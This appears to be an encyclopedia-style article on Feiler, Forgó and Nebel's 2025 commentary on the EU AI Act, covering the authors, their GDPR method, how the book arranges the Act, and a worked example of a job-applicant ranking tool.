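# The EU AI Act: A Commentary, by Lukas Feiler, Nikolaus Forgó and Michaela Nebel

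## The book, its authors and the law it explains

*The EU AI Act: A Commentary* (2025), by Lukas Feiler, Nikolaus Forgó and Michaela Nebel, is a 501-page English-language book on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's formal name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. After a general introduction, the book goes through the Act article by article.

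The British publisher Globe Law and Business released the book on 27 October 2025 as a hardback (ISBN 978-1-83723-106-5) and an e-book (ISBN 978-1-83723-107-2). It set the hardback's list price at £195, with a quarter off for advance orders. The German bookseller Schweitzer has listed the e-book at €290.99. Buyers can easily confuse the book with *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act: A Commentary*, which Forgó co-edited with Pehlivan and Valcke and which Wolters Kluwer published in November 2024.

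### Regulations, articles, recitals and annexes

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. National parliaments do not have to turn it into national law first, as they do with a directive, the EU's other main kind of legislation. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), a manual for people who draft EU laws, gives an invented example. A regulation would read "Every company shall keep a register", while a directive would read "Member States shall ensure that every company keeps a register", and each state would then write its own rule. The AI Act is a regulation, so a company in Lisbon or Tallinn has to read the Act itself to learn its duties. The Act exists in all the EU's official languages, and an English-language commentary works from one of them.

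The AI Act's 113 articles create rights, duties and powers. The 180 recitals before them are numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law. According to official notes to Britain's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018), recitals are not substantive provisions of law, and lawyers start from the wording of the provision itself. If that is ambiguous, the recitals and a comparison with other language versions can help to establish its purpose.

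The definition of an AI system shows why this matters. Under Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 helps to decide whether a payroll program with fixed formulas does that, because it states that the definition should not cover systems that rest only on rules people have written for carrying out operations automatically. No article contains that exclusion, so a lawyer can cite the recital in favour of a narrow reading of "infers" but could not use it to exempt a system that Article 3 plainly covers.

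The 13 annexes come after the articles and contain mostly lists and technical detail. They are binding because articles refer to them. Annex III, for instance, lists sensitive uses of AI, and Article 6(2) makes systems for those uses high-risk. Article 7 allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend that list within limits, so the reach of the Act can change without any change to the wording of its articles.

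### The AI Act as adopted

The Commission proposed the law in 2021. According to European Sources Online, Parliament formally endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did so on 21 May. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most of the world's attempts to govern AI. The EU chose binding rules and based much of how they work on its product regulation, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Under that system, a manufacturer must show that a product meets set requirements and affix the CE mark, and authorities then monitor the market. The AI Act puts most of the burden on the provider, who develops an AI system or model (or has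 it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer, who uses a system under their own authority for something other than personal, non-professional activity, has lighter duties.

Article 5 bans some practices outright, including social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, and scraping faces from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public spaces only in narrow cases.

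High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a machine or medical device, or is itself such a product, and EU product law requires an outside body to check that product. A system can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. They must also ensure that the systems are accurate, robust and secure. Deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign competent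 people to oversee the system, and some must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine unless this is obvious, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. Providers must document these models, inform those companies about them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.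 Fines for breaching the Article 5 bans can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The duties did not all start at once. Article 113, in its original wording, set four dates:

- **2 February 2025:** the general provisions, among them a duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough, and the bans.
- **2 August 2025:** the rules on general-purpose models, on governance, on confidentiality, on penalties and on the bodies that check high-risk systems.
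- **2 August 2026:** most of the rest, including the transparency duties and the requirements for Annex III systems.
- **2 August 2027:** the rules for AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to.

Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, was an exception and did not apply until August 2026. For a year, those providers therefore had duties that the Commission could not enforce with fines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended parts of this timetable.

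### What an article-by-article commentary does

A law of this kind leaves many questions open, and German-speaking lawyers turn to commentaries, books that print each provision and then discuss the questions that arise in applying it. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (Prior, Wais and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German tort law. The civil code makes people liable for injury to another person's "health", but the wording leaves unclear whether this includes psychological trauma from witnessing a terrible event. A judge who opens a commentary at that paragraph finds the definitions that courts and scholars have proposed, earlier decisions on similar facts, and the arguments for and against including such trauma.

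A commentary has to discuss every article of a law, so readers can look up the one that troubles them. A textbook is usually arranged by topic and can skip provisions that do not fit, while a compliance guide turns the law into a list of tasks and tends to leave out the doubts. Suppose an employer's software sorts job applications by whether they are complete. Annex III covers software that filters applications, but perhaps this is only a "narrow procedural task". The employer's lawyer would go straight to the commentary on Article 6 and hope to find the point argued there. The legal scholar Christian Djeffal points out in Verfassungsblog's *A Commentary on Commentaries* (2014) that because the explanations follow the order of the law, readers must work out for themselves which parts bear on their problem. Commentaries traditionally address this with general remarks at the front of the book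 or of a chapter.

Ralf Michaels, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law, finds rule-by-rule commentaries mainly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and far less in common law countries. Djeffal suspects that training explains much of this. Candidates in the second German state exam may bring only the law and certain commentaries, and many lawyers go on using the same ones for the rest of their careers. The University of Münster's *Structure and Function of Commentaries in Legal Discourse*, which presents a study by David Kästle-Lamparter, states that German lawyers in practice take the content of a rule from the commentary rather than the statute. *The EU AI Act: A Commentary*, written in English by authors from Vienna and Frankfurt, brings this habit to readers who may never have used such a book.

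Commentaries probably matter most while a law is young. Courts decide only the disputes that reach them, so many provisions go a long time without a ruling. Prior and colleagues collected 4,555 publicly available decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice that cite the civil code, which dates from 1900. Half of the code's provisions appeared in three decisions or fewer. The gap in case law was far wider for the AI Act. When the book came out in October 2025, the requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so no court could have ruled on a breach. At that stage, a lawyer has to reason from the wording, the recitals, the drafting history, comparison with older laws and whatever official guidance exists. Prior and colleagues note that when a new kind of case arrives, a well-founded concept from the literature can be the starting point for the court's decision.

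It is only a starting point, though. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what an EU law means, and national courts can refer questions to it. A judge may adopt a commentator's reading, reject it or not consult the book at all. Its weight depends on its reasons and on the reputation of the people who wrote it, and a court outside the German-speaking world may give it less. This is also why practitioners want commentators to say which interpretation they favour. Prior and colleagues had language models write commentaries from court decisions alone. The results were often well structured, but they did not weigh competing interpretations against each other, which is what lawyers often consult a commentary for. The German Science Council, which advises on research policy, argues in a report discussed by Djeffal that the need for competing opinions also justifies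 having several commentaries on one important law. The Council added that demand in the book market is not a sufficient measure of a commentary's academic value.

### The authors

Djeffal observes that practitioners write or heavily influence the commentaries in most fields of German law. Two of this book's three authors are practising lawyers at Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, and the third is a professor.

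Lukas Feiler is a partner at Baker McKenzie in Vienna. According to the firm's profile, *Dr. Lukas Feiler*, he specialises in technology litigation, heads the office's Commercial, Data, IPTech and Trade practice and leads its AI Desk. Before practising law, he worked as a software developer and system administrator in New York, Vienna and Leeds. He received his doctorate in law from the University of Vienna in 2011 and teaches data protection and AI law there and at the city's Sigmund Freud University. *Lukas Feiler, CIPP/E*, his profile at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), lists him as co-author of several books on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data), cyber security and the AI Act.

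He usually argues for companies. He represented Google before the Court of Justice in a dispute over which member state may regulate an online service, and he has acted in more than 25 cases against the data protection activist Max Schrems and his organisation noyb. In one AI case, he defended a financial company against a claim that it had to disclose the logic of its software for detecting money laundering. The AI Act raises a similar question, because Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

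Nikolaus Forgó has spent his career at universities. The University of Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Nikolaus Forgó* lists law studies in Vienna and Paris, ten years as a university assistant in Vienna, and a professorship of IT law and legal informatics at Leibniz University Hannover from 2000 to 2017. He was also the university's data protection officer and later its chief information officer, so he has had to apply data protection law as well as teach it. Since October 2017 he has been professor of IT and IP law in Vienna, where he heads the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law. He has sat on Austria's Data Protection Council since 2018 and its AI Advisory Board since December 2023.

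The University of Vienna's profile of Nikolaus Forgó lists among his publications a 2025 primer on AI governance and liability in Europe and a 2024 article in *Nature Medicine*, written with Barbara Prainsack. The article's title criticizes the law, stating that the new regulation "seeks to reduce risk without assessing public benefit".

Baker McKenzie's *Dr. Michaela Nebel (geb. Weigl)* lists Michaela Nebel as a partner in the Frankfurt office and co-head of the firm's German Information Technology Group. She wrote her doctoral thesis at the University of Passau on privacy in the Web 2.0, was admitted to practise in 2011 and spent half of 2014 in the firm's San Francisco office. She later spent two years on secondment at a large financial institution, advising it on the GDPR. Her clients are mostly companies that operate worldwide, and she advises several of them on their use of AI systems.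 She and Feiler both advise businesses of the kind the Act regulates, though this alone does not show how they resolve any disputed point in the book.

Nebel has published many articles on data protection and e-commerce law. She also co-wrote the three authors' English-language commentary on the GDPR, whose 2018 edition lists her under her birth name, Michaela Weigl. The heading of the firm's page about her gives that name after "geb.", the German for "née", and the page credits her with co-writing such a commentary. The second edition, Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2021), uses her present name.

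## The method the authors developed in their GDPR commentaries

The authors had been writing commentaries on the GDPR for almost a decade when the AI Act book came out. The first, Feiler and Forgó's *EU-Datenschutz-Grundverordnung. Kurzkommentar* (2016), was a 420-page "short commentary" in German. The GDPR did not apply until 25 May 2018, so they had to explain it before any court or authority had enforced it, much as they later did with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

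Michaela Nebel, then named Weigl, joined Feiler and Forgó for an English commentary, *The EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2018), which Globe Law and Business published in association with German Law Publishers. The back cover recommends it to professors, students and lawyers preparing for compliance. The imprint describes it as "a general guide only". That is probably a standard disclaimer, but it suits a book of 333 pages, with fewer than three pages on average for each of the GDPR's 99 articles, including the text of the article itself. Scherer and Kiparski (2018) published a two-page review of it in the German journal *Computer und Recht*.

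For the 2021 second edition, Feiler and colleagues added new rulings of the Court of Justice and guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities agree on how to read the GDPR. The book grew by only ten pages, so the authors probably added most of this material to their existing explanations a sentence or two at a time.

The German book grew much more. Forgó and Feiler's *EU-DSGVO und DSG* (2022) has 658 pages, about 120 of them on Austria's data protection act, the Datenschutzgesetz (DSG). The authors did not comment on most of the act's police provisions. They also added a list of national court cases awaiting answers from the Court of Justice on data protection questions. Article 28 of the GDPR, on companies that process data on someone else's behalf, takes up 13 pages here and only four in the 2018 English book, which was clearly more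 compact even if the page formats differ.

### Overview first, then the margin number

The English and the enlarged German commentaries both open with a practical introduction, arranged by topic in the same 21 chapters. The authors then print the law in order and explain each article. In *Eine Praxiseinführung in die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*, the introduction to the 2022 edition, Feiler and Forgó explain that it provides a quick overview and refers readers to GDPR articles or margin numbers for details. Margin numbers appear beside the commentary's paragraphs so that lawyers can cite them exactly.

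Suppose a manager wants to know whether the GDPR covers a single paper file. The introduction explains in a few lines that the law covers paper records only if they belong to a structured filing system, such as personnel files sorted by name. A manager who needs more detail can follow the reference "Art 2 Rz 6" to margin number (*Randziffer*, or Rz) 6 in the commentary on Article 2.

The authors write this part for businesses. They list five first steps for controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and five for processors, who handle data on a controller's behalf. They warn that these steps do not guarantee full compliance but help a company focus its staff and money on the central points. Under the older directive, processors had few duties, which made the role attractive. The GDPR exposes them to the same fines as controllers, and the authors observe that many companies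 now try to become controllers, because only a controller may use the data for its own purposes.

Some of these short answers take legal positions of their own. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they follow the law's principles. Feiler and Forgó read this as a duty to have the evidence, and they think an authority can force a company to comply with that duty but cannot fine it for a breach. They reject reading Article 5(2) as a rule on the burden of proof, under which a company that cannot prove its compliance has to pay a fine, because that would conflict with the presumption of innocence. Businesses will like this answer, but it is open to challenge, because Article 83(5) allows fines for breaches of the basic principles under Article 5, and the duty to demonstrate compliance is part of that article. The introduction presents the position as settled,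 with a reference to margin number 23, so a reader who skips the reference may not notice that the point is arguable.

### A gap in the GDPR and an analogy to fill it

In another passage, the authors mark their reading as an opinion. They first explain that although the GDPR is a regulation, many of its articles contain opening clauses, which let each member state make its own rule on a particular point. States may decide, for example, from what age a child can consent to the processing of personal data by an online service, whether authorities can fine public bodies, and whether more companies must appoint a data protection officer. States have almost unlimited freedom to make rules on employee data. Feiler and Forgó conclude that one must always read the GDPR together with a national act, and they mention that lawyers therefore also call it a "limping regulation".

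But it isn't always clear which country's national act applies. For example, a company headquartered in Vienna might run an online game and rely on its players' consent to process their data. A 15-year-old signs up in a member state that has kept the GDPR's default minimum age for consent of 16, while Austria has lowered it to 14. The child's consent is valid under Austrian law but invalid under the law of the child's own country, and according to the authors, the GDPR contains no rule for choosing between the two.

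They call this a *planwidrige Lücke*, a gap that runs contrary to the legislature's plan. German-speaking lawyers normally may extend a rule to a case outside its wording only if the legislature left the case open by oversight, not on purpose. To fill the gap, the authors choose the nearest existing rule, the one on supervision. When a company processes data across borders, Article 56 makes the authority in the country of its main establishment the lead authority, so that the company deals mostly with one regulator. The authors use the same test to choose the applicable law, so if a company has a lead authority, in principle only the national act of that authority's country applies. In the case of the game, the lead authority is Austrian, so Austrian law governs and the child's consent is valid.

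The introduction refers readers to margin number 5 on Article 92 for the full argument. A lawyer looking up the age of consent under Article 8 would have little reason to turn there, since Article 92 deals with the Commission's power to adopt supplementary rules. Djeffal described this difficulty, and the authors use the introduction to address it.

There are good arguments for the analogy. Without it, the Austrian authority would have to apply the age limits of every country in which the game has players, so the company would face up to 27 sets of national rules despite having a single regulator. Recital 153 of the GDPR, which concerns journalism and other forms of expression, also lends the analogy some support. Where national exemptions differ, it refers to the law of the member state to which the controller is subject.

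A critic could use the same recital against the authors. It suggests that the drafters had noticed the problem, so their silence elsewhere may have been a choice. The authors write that the legislature created the opening clauses deliberately, as a compromise, and so accepted differences between the states. If the states wanted to keep their own rules, they may also have wanted those rules to protect their own residents. The authors could answer that a legislature can want national differences without having thought about what happens when two national laws apply to the same case. That seems to me a plausible account of how compromises come about, but it is hard to prove.

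Jurisdiction and applicable law are also separate questions. Courts regularly decide cases under foreign law, so a rule about which authority leads does not determine which act that authority must apply.

The analogy is weakest in employment. If a company headquartered in Dublin employs people in Vienna, it would be odd for Irish rules on employee data to displace the rules Austria made for workplaces on its territory. The words "in principle" leave room for an exception here. The analogy also doesn't cover companies with no establishment in the EU, because they have no lead authority under Article 56. The GDPR applies to these companies if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and Feiler and Forgó explain that the rule on offers is meant to make them compete on the same terms as European firms. But such a company might have to follow many national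 acts while its European competitor follows one.

### The two English books side by side

The tables of contents of the 2018 GDPR commentary and the AI Act commentary have much in common:

| | GDPR commentary (2018) | AI Act commentary (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening pages | Abbreviations, list of recitals | Preface, abbreviations, list of recitals |
| Introduction | 21 chapters, 28 pages | 7 chapters, 38 pages |
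| Questions about scope | What, who and where | What, to whom, where and when |
| End of the introduction | Fines, then civil liability and private enforcement | Fines, then liability and enforcement by private individuals |
| Text and commentary | 99 articles, 284 pages | 113 articles, 372 pages, then 13 annexes, 54 pages |
| Closing pages | Index, about the authors | Index, about the authors |

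In both books the list of recitals takes up about two pages, which is too short to include the recitals themselves. But according to its back cover, Feiler and colleagues' GDPR book contains their full text. The authors therefore probably printed each recital with the article it helps to explain and included the list to help readers find them. The similar list in the AI Act book suggests the same arrangement.

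The introductions differ most in what comes between scope and fines. The 2018 GDPR introduction puts the most important steps to take before 25 May 2018 near the front, then goes through a company's tasks, such as writing privacy notices, keeping records and reporting data breaches. The AI Act introduction replaces the chapter of first steps with one on EU product regulation, presumably because many data protection lawyers have never dealt with a CE mark. It also sorts duties by role, from provider to deployer, which suits the AI Act because it spreads duties along a supply chain, whereas the GDPR mainly addresses controllers and processors. The extra question about scope, "When does the AI Act apply?", is there because the AI Act has several starting dates and the GDPR had only one.

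### How far the AI Act book descends from the GDPR books

The two English commentaries share their authors, their publisher and much of their layout. This suggests that the authors modelled the later one on the earlier one, though the publisher's description of Feiler, Forgó and Nebel (2025) does not mention the GDPR commentary. Some of the similarities are weak evidence, since any article-by-article commentary follows the order of the law and most have an index. The plain questions about scope and the matching ends of the introductions are better evidence because the genre does not require them. But similar headings cannot show that the authors interpret the AI Act as they interpreted the GDPR, or that they fill gaps in the Act by analogy.

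The English commentary may also have a closer forerunner in *KI-VO*, a German book on the AI Act by Feiler and Forgó. The Austrian bookseller facultas advertised it as a practical introduction and overview in its catalogue *Wissen* (2025), which appeared in the first half of the year, before the English commentary. If the commentary grew out of *KI-VO*, the authors repeated what they seem to have done with the GDPR, when two of them wrote in German first and Nebel joined for the English version. Feiler could also draw on the commentary on Article 3, the AI Act's long list of definitions, that he had written with Beat König for the Wolters Kluwer volume Forgó co-edited in 2024.

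## How the book arranges and reads the AI Act

The introduction to *The EU AI Act: A Commentary* has seven chapters, according to the table of contents from Globe Law and Business. They cover scope, product regulation, the risk categories, the duties of each kind of company, measures to promote innovation, enforcement by authorities, and liability.

The chapter on duties is the longest, at about 12 pages. It covers providers, importers, distributors, deployers and authorised representatives in turn, so a wholesaler that resells AI software can go straight to pages 43 and 44. It also has headings for duties regarding "other AI systems", meaning those outside the high-risk and special transparency rules. These headings are a little surprising, because the diagram in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) marks AI with minimal or no risk as "not regulated". For providers and deployers,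 the authors probably have Article 4 in mind, because its duty on AI literacy applies whatever the risk. But Article 4 doesn't mention importers or distributors, who have the same heading. The authors may derive some duty for them from general product law, or may use the heading to explain that there is none.

### Where the pages go

| Part of the Act | Pages in the book | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, definitions | 85–124 | 40 |
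| Article 4, AI literacy | 125–126 | 2 |
| Article 5, prohibited practices | 127–148 | 22 |
| Chapter III, high-risk systems | 149–272 | 124 |
| Article 50, transparency | 273–280 | 8 |
| Chapter V, general-purpose models | 281–302 | 22 |
| Chapter VI, support for innovation | 303–326 | 24 |
| Chapter IX, monitoring and enforcement | 343–394 | 52 |
| Annex III, list of high-risk uses | 441–460 | 20 |

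High-risk systems take up a third of the 372 pages on the articles. These counts include the Act's own text, which fills 144 pages of the EU's Official Journal with its recitals and annexes. Every article also seems to start on a new page, which adds white space after the short ones. The chapter on innovation is two pages longer than the one on general-purpose models because the Act's articles on innovation are wordy, so the difference is little evidence that the authors care more about innovation.

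The book gives 34 pages to 12 of the 13 annexes and 20 to Annex III alone, which lists eight areas and takes up only about three pages of the Official Journal. Much of the space for Annex III must therefore go to commentary or recitals. The length is justified, because a single line of this annex can decide whether a company has to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems or almost none. The 68 definitions in Article 3 get a little over half a page each on average, including their wording, so some of the explanations must be very short.

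The book's two pages on Article 4 may be enough, since the article was originally one sentence. But when the book came out, Article 4 was one of the few duties that already applied to almost every company using AI at work, so a section's length is a poor guide to how many readers need it. The book has 22 pages on general-purpose models, or 41 including the enforcement of those rules, the fines and three related annexes, which it covers elsewhere. Page counts also don't measure how well the authors argue or how often they mention an opposing view.

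### The Act as product regulation

The second chapter of the introduction, "The AI Act as an instrument of product regulation", begins on page 28, before the authors explain which AI is prohibited or high-risk. It is the clearest sign in the table of contents that they understand the law as product regulation. Its sections cover EU product regulation in general, standards, outside assessment bodies and the relationship with other product laws.

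Product regulation first sets requirements in general terms. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. The EU then asks European standards organisations to work out the technical detail in "harmonised standards". These are voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" under Article 41.

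Before marketing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the requirements. In some cases the assessment must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has examined and reported to the Commission. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, which can be digital for software. After that, market surveillance authorities can demand documents, investigate the system, and order the provider to correct it or take it off the market.

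Much of this was still missing when the book appeared. The Commission had asked for standards in May 2023, but European Parliament Research reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. In 2025, providers could therefore read in the commentary on Article 40 how a standard would help them, but they had none to follow yet.

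#### Reasons to read it this way

The Act's vocabulary supports the authors' heading well. Importers, distributors and "placing on the market" come from the law on goods and have no counterpart in the GDPR. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who may never meet the people a system affects. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for its internal market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, relies on that article alone. The amending regulation's recitals also apply the idea of individual units to AI. A provider that lawfully marketed one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start to apply can keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged.

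Reading the Act as product law is also useful while there is no case law on it. Lawyers have argued for decades about terms such as "placing on the market" in disputes over ordinary goods, and their answers can be applied to the Act.

Legal scholars give this approach some support. Eisenberger (2024), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the Act is much better than its reputation. She asks why a sausage stand in Vienna has to meet more requirements than the companies that put AI language models on the world market. The comparison makes most sense if AI is seen as something that should pass checks before it reaches the public. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, a 2021 guide to the Commission's proposal, describes documentation, training and monitoring duties as the way to prevent harm to public interests and rights.

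Another heading in the introduction, which refers to "prohibited AI systems", may reflect the same outlook. Article 5 prohibits "practices" rather than systems, so the same emotion recognition software can be illegal in an office and legal in a clinic. The wording may just be shorthand, though, since the book's heading for Article 5 keeps the Act's term.

#### Reasons to read it as fundamental-rights law

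An engineer can test whether a lift holds its load before anyone steps in, but whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly depends on who applies, for which job, and what the recruiter does with the result. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society groups about the Act, and several interviewees questioned its fixed risk categories because many harms depend on context. The study recommends a separate EU law on AI in employment, based on the Treaty's article on social policy. This recommendation suggests that product rules are not enough to protect people at work.

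Four provisions in particular look more like rights law than product law:

- **Article 27 (p. 228):** certain deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.
- **Article 77 (p. 364):** bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation about high-risk systems.
- **Article 85 (p. 380):** anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority.
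- **Article 86 (p. 381):** people can demand an explanation of certain decisions that affect them.

Most of the areas in Annex III count as high-risk because people can lose a job, a loan or asylum, not because a machine might injure them. The original Act also has a second legal basis, Article 16 of the Treaty, on data protection. According to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, a 2024 article, the Act mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment, but its provisions mainly concern risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* criticizes the 2021 proposal for conflating trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, because a system can pass its conformity assessment without having earned anyone's trust.

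Even so, the four rights provisions rely heavily on product regulation. A complaint under Article 85 goes to a market surveillance authority, which must take it into account but does not have to give the complainant a decision. Since the 2026 amendments, equality bodies also obtain their documents through that authority. The four articles take up 11 pages of the book, compared with 40 for notified bodies, standards, conformity assessment and registration, but they are also much shorter in the Act.

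The heading therefore seems right about how the Act works, but fundamental rights better explain why the legislature included recruitment or credit scoring. An "instrument" of product regulation can serve rights as well as safety, so the heading doesn't show how the authors would decide a case where the two approaches lead to different results.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in Vienna buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The supplier trained it on past hiring decisions, and it scores applicants on how well they are likely to do the job. A recruiter reads the list and decides whom to invite. The company's lawyer could use the book's page numbers to work through the problem. The answers given for each step come from the Act, and the authors may disagree with some of them.

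The overview of deployers' duties for high-risk systems begins on page 44. To use it, the lawyer has to know whether the company is a deployer and whether the tool is high-risk. Under the definitions in Article 3 (p. 85), the company is the deployer and the supplier is the provider. The tool also meets the definition of an AI system, since it infers its scores from patterns in earlier decisions.

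To find out whether the tool is high-risk, the lawyer goes from Article 6 (p. 149) to Annex III (p. 441), where point 4 includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to filter applications and evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform a "preparatory task", and the supplier might argue that the tool qualifies because a human makes the decision and the ranking only prepares it. But a system in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, which the Act, following the GDPR, defines as using personal data automatically to evaluate a person, for example to predict their performance at work. The tool is meant to do this, so the exemption doesn't apply. The supplier of software that only checks whether applications are complete would have a much better case, because that software doesn't evaluate anyone.

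Article 26 (p. 221) requires the company to follow the supplier's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the tool. If the company controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the tool if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk.

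The company also has to tell applicants about the tool, because Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them. Article 26(7) separately requires employers to inform "workers" and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Applicants are arguably not yet workers, so this second duty may not cover them, but the company would have to inform the works council if it also used the tool for promotions.

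Article 27 (p. 228), which requires a fundamental rights assessment, usually does not apply to private employers. It covers public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A bank therefore has to assess its credit scoring system but not its hiring tool. A private hospital might have to assess even a tool for hiring accountants, because it may well provide a public service and the wording does not limit the duty to systems used for that service. The GDPR can require a separate assessment in any of these cases.

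Article 86 lets a rejected applicant demand an explanation from the company, not the tool's supplier, if the decision relied on the tool's output and significantly affected the applicant in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (p. 381). The company must then explain what role the tool played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 gives no right to a new decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern those made without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 may help most when a recruiter made the final decision.

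#### The company puts its own name on the tool

The company now renames the tool after itself and offers it to its subsidiaries. Under Article 25 (p. 215), anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market counts as its provider. The company must therefore meet the duties in Article 16 (p. 191), which include technical documentation, a quality management system, a conformity assessment, the CE mark and registration. It can carry out the assessment itself, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that involve a notified body, according to the European Union's 2026 amendments. If the company keeps using the tool, it also keeps its duties as a deployer. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027.

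The original supplier stops being the provider of that system but has to cooperate, for example by handing over documentation. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide by compliance professionals, regard rebranding as a fairly straightforward way to become a provider. They find it much harder to say when a change to a system is a "substantial modification", which also makes whoever changes it a provider. A company that gets its role wrong risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

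Rebranding may be less straightforward than that, because Article 25 applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the duties differently. A product lawyer would probably say that the company cannot sign a contract leaving all the duties with the supplier, because a business that sells goods under its own name normally counts as their manufacturer, and a contract only settles who pays in the end. The wording gives the company some room to argue the opposite. A lawyer concerned with applicants' rights might care less about the name than about who can retrain the tool, which is probably still the supplier.

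### The authors' own statements on the Act

Baker McKenzie lists Feiler's court case about money laundering software, but the case is weak evidence of his own opinion of Article 86, because a lawyer in court argues for the client.

Forgó has criticized the Act under his own name since before its adoption. In his 2023 article on the Commission's proposal, *Zur Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz, auch in der Strafverfolgung*, he argued that a complicated system of rules, exceptions and counter-exceptions hid conflicts between fundamental rights. He wanted the ethical assumptions behind them clarified. This starting point differs from product regulation, though an author can use both.

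In their March 2024 *Nature Medicine* article, *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk*, Forgó and Barbara Prainsack argued that the Act could hinder new technology and still fail to protect the public, because it takes risks into account but not benefits.

Forgó gave examples in Rudolphina's *We should not be afraid of AI*, an interview with the University of Vienna's magazine before a panel discussion in June 2024. He summed up the Act's position on live facial recognition as "We do not want this in Europe, unless we need it." He saw good arguments on both sides but complained that the debate had reached only a few experts. He described one possible benefit of AI as a system that knows how much risk a patient is willing to accept. In his example, nine out of ten coughs are harmless, so X-raying everyone exposes most patients to needless radiation, but X-raying nobody misses the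 tenth case. Patients rarely know which way their doctor leans. Forgó thinks AI could give them back some control, perhaps even if they do not understand exactly how it reaches its advice. But he accepted that transparency matters, because past data can contain prejudices.

He also told Rudolphina that the Act pays too little attention to how it interacts with the GDPR and other EU laws, and that it is unclear which authority is responsible when AI harms someone. The rejected applicant in Vienna would notice this, since the complaint might concern market surveillance, data protection and discrimination at once. In the book's introduction, about three of the seven pages on enforcement cover which authority is responsible for market surveillance. The introduction has no heading on the GDPR, which is unexpected from three data protection specialists. The book may cover the overlap under Article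 2 (p. 70), which states that data protection law continues to apply.

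## Readers, reception and changes in the law since publication

Globe Law and Business advertises *The EU AI Act: A Commentary* to businesses as a source of "initial guidance and pragmatic solutions", and to lawyers, judges and other legal professionals as a tool for a complicated body of rules. The back cover of the GDPR commentary also mentioned professors and students, but the publisher's description of this book does not.

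The rest of the description is advertising. It praises the authors' "diverse perspectives", though two of the three are partners in the same law firm. The University of Vienna's record of the book repeats most of the description but changes "valuable reference" to "essential reference", so it isn't an independent opinion either.

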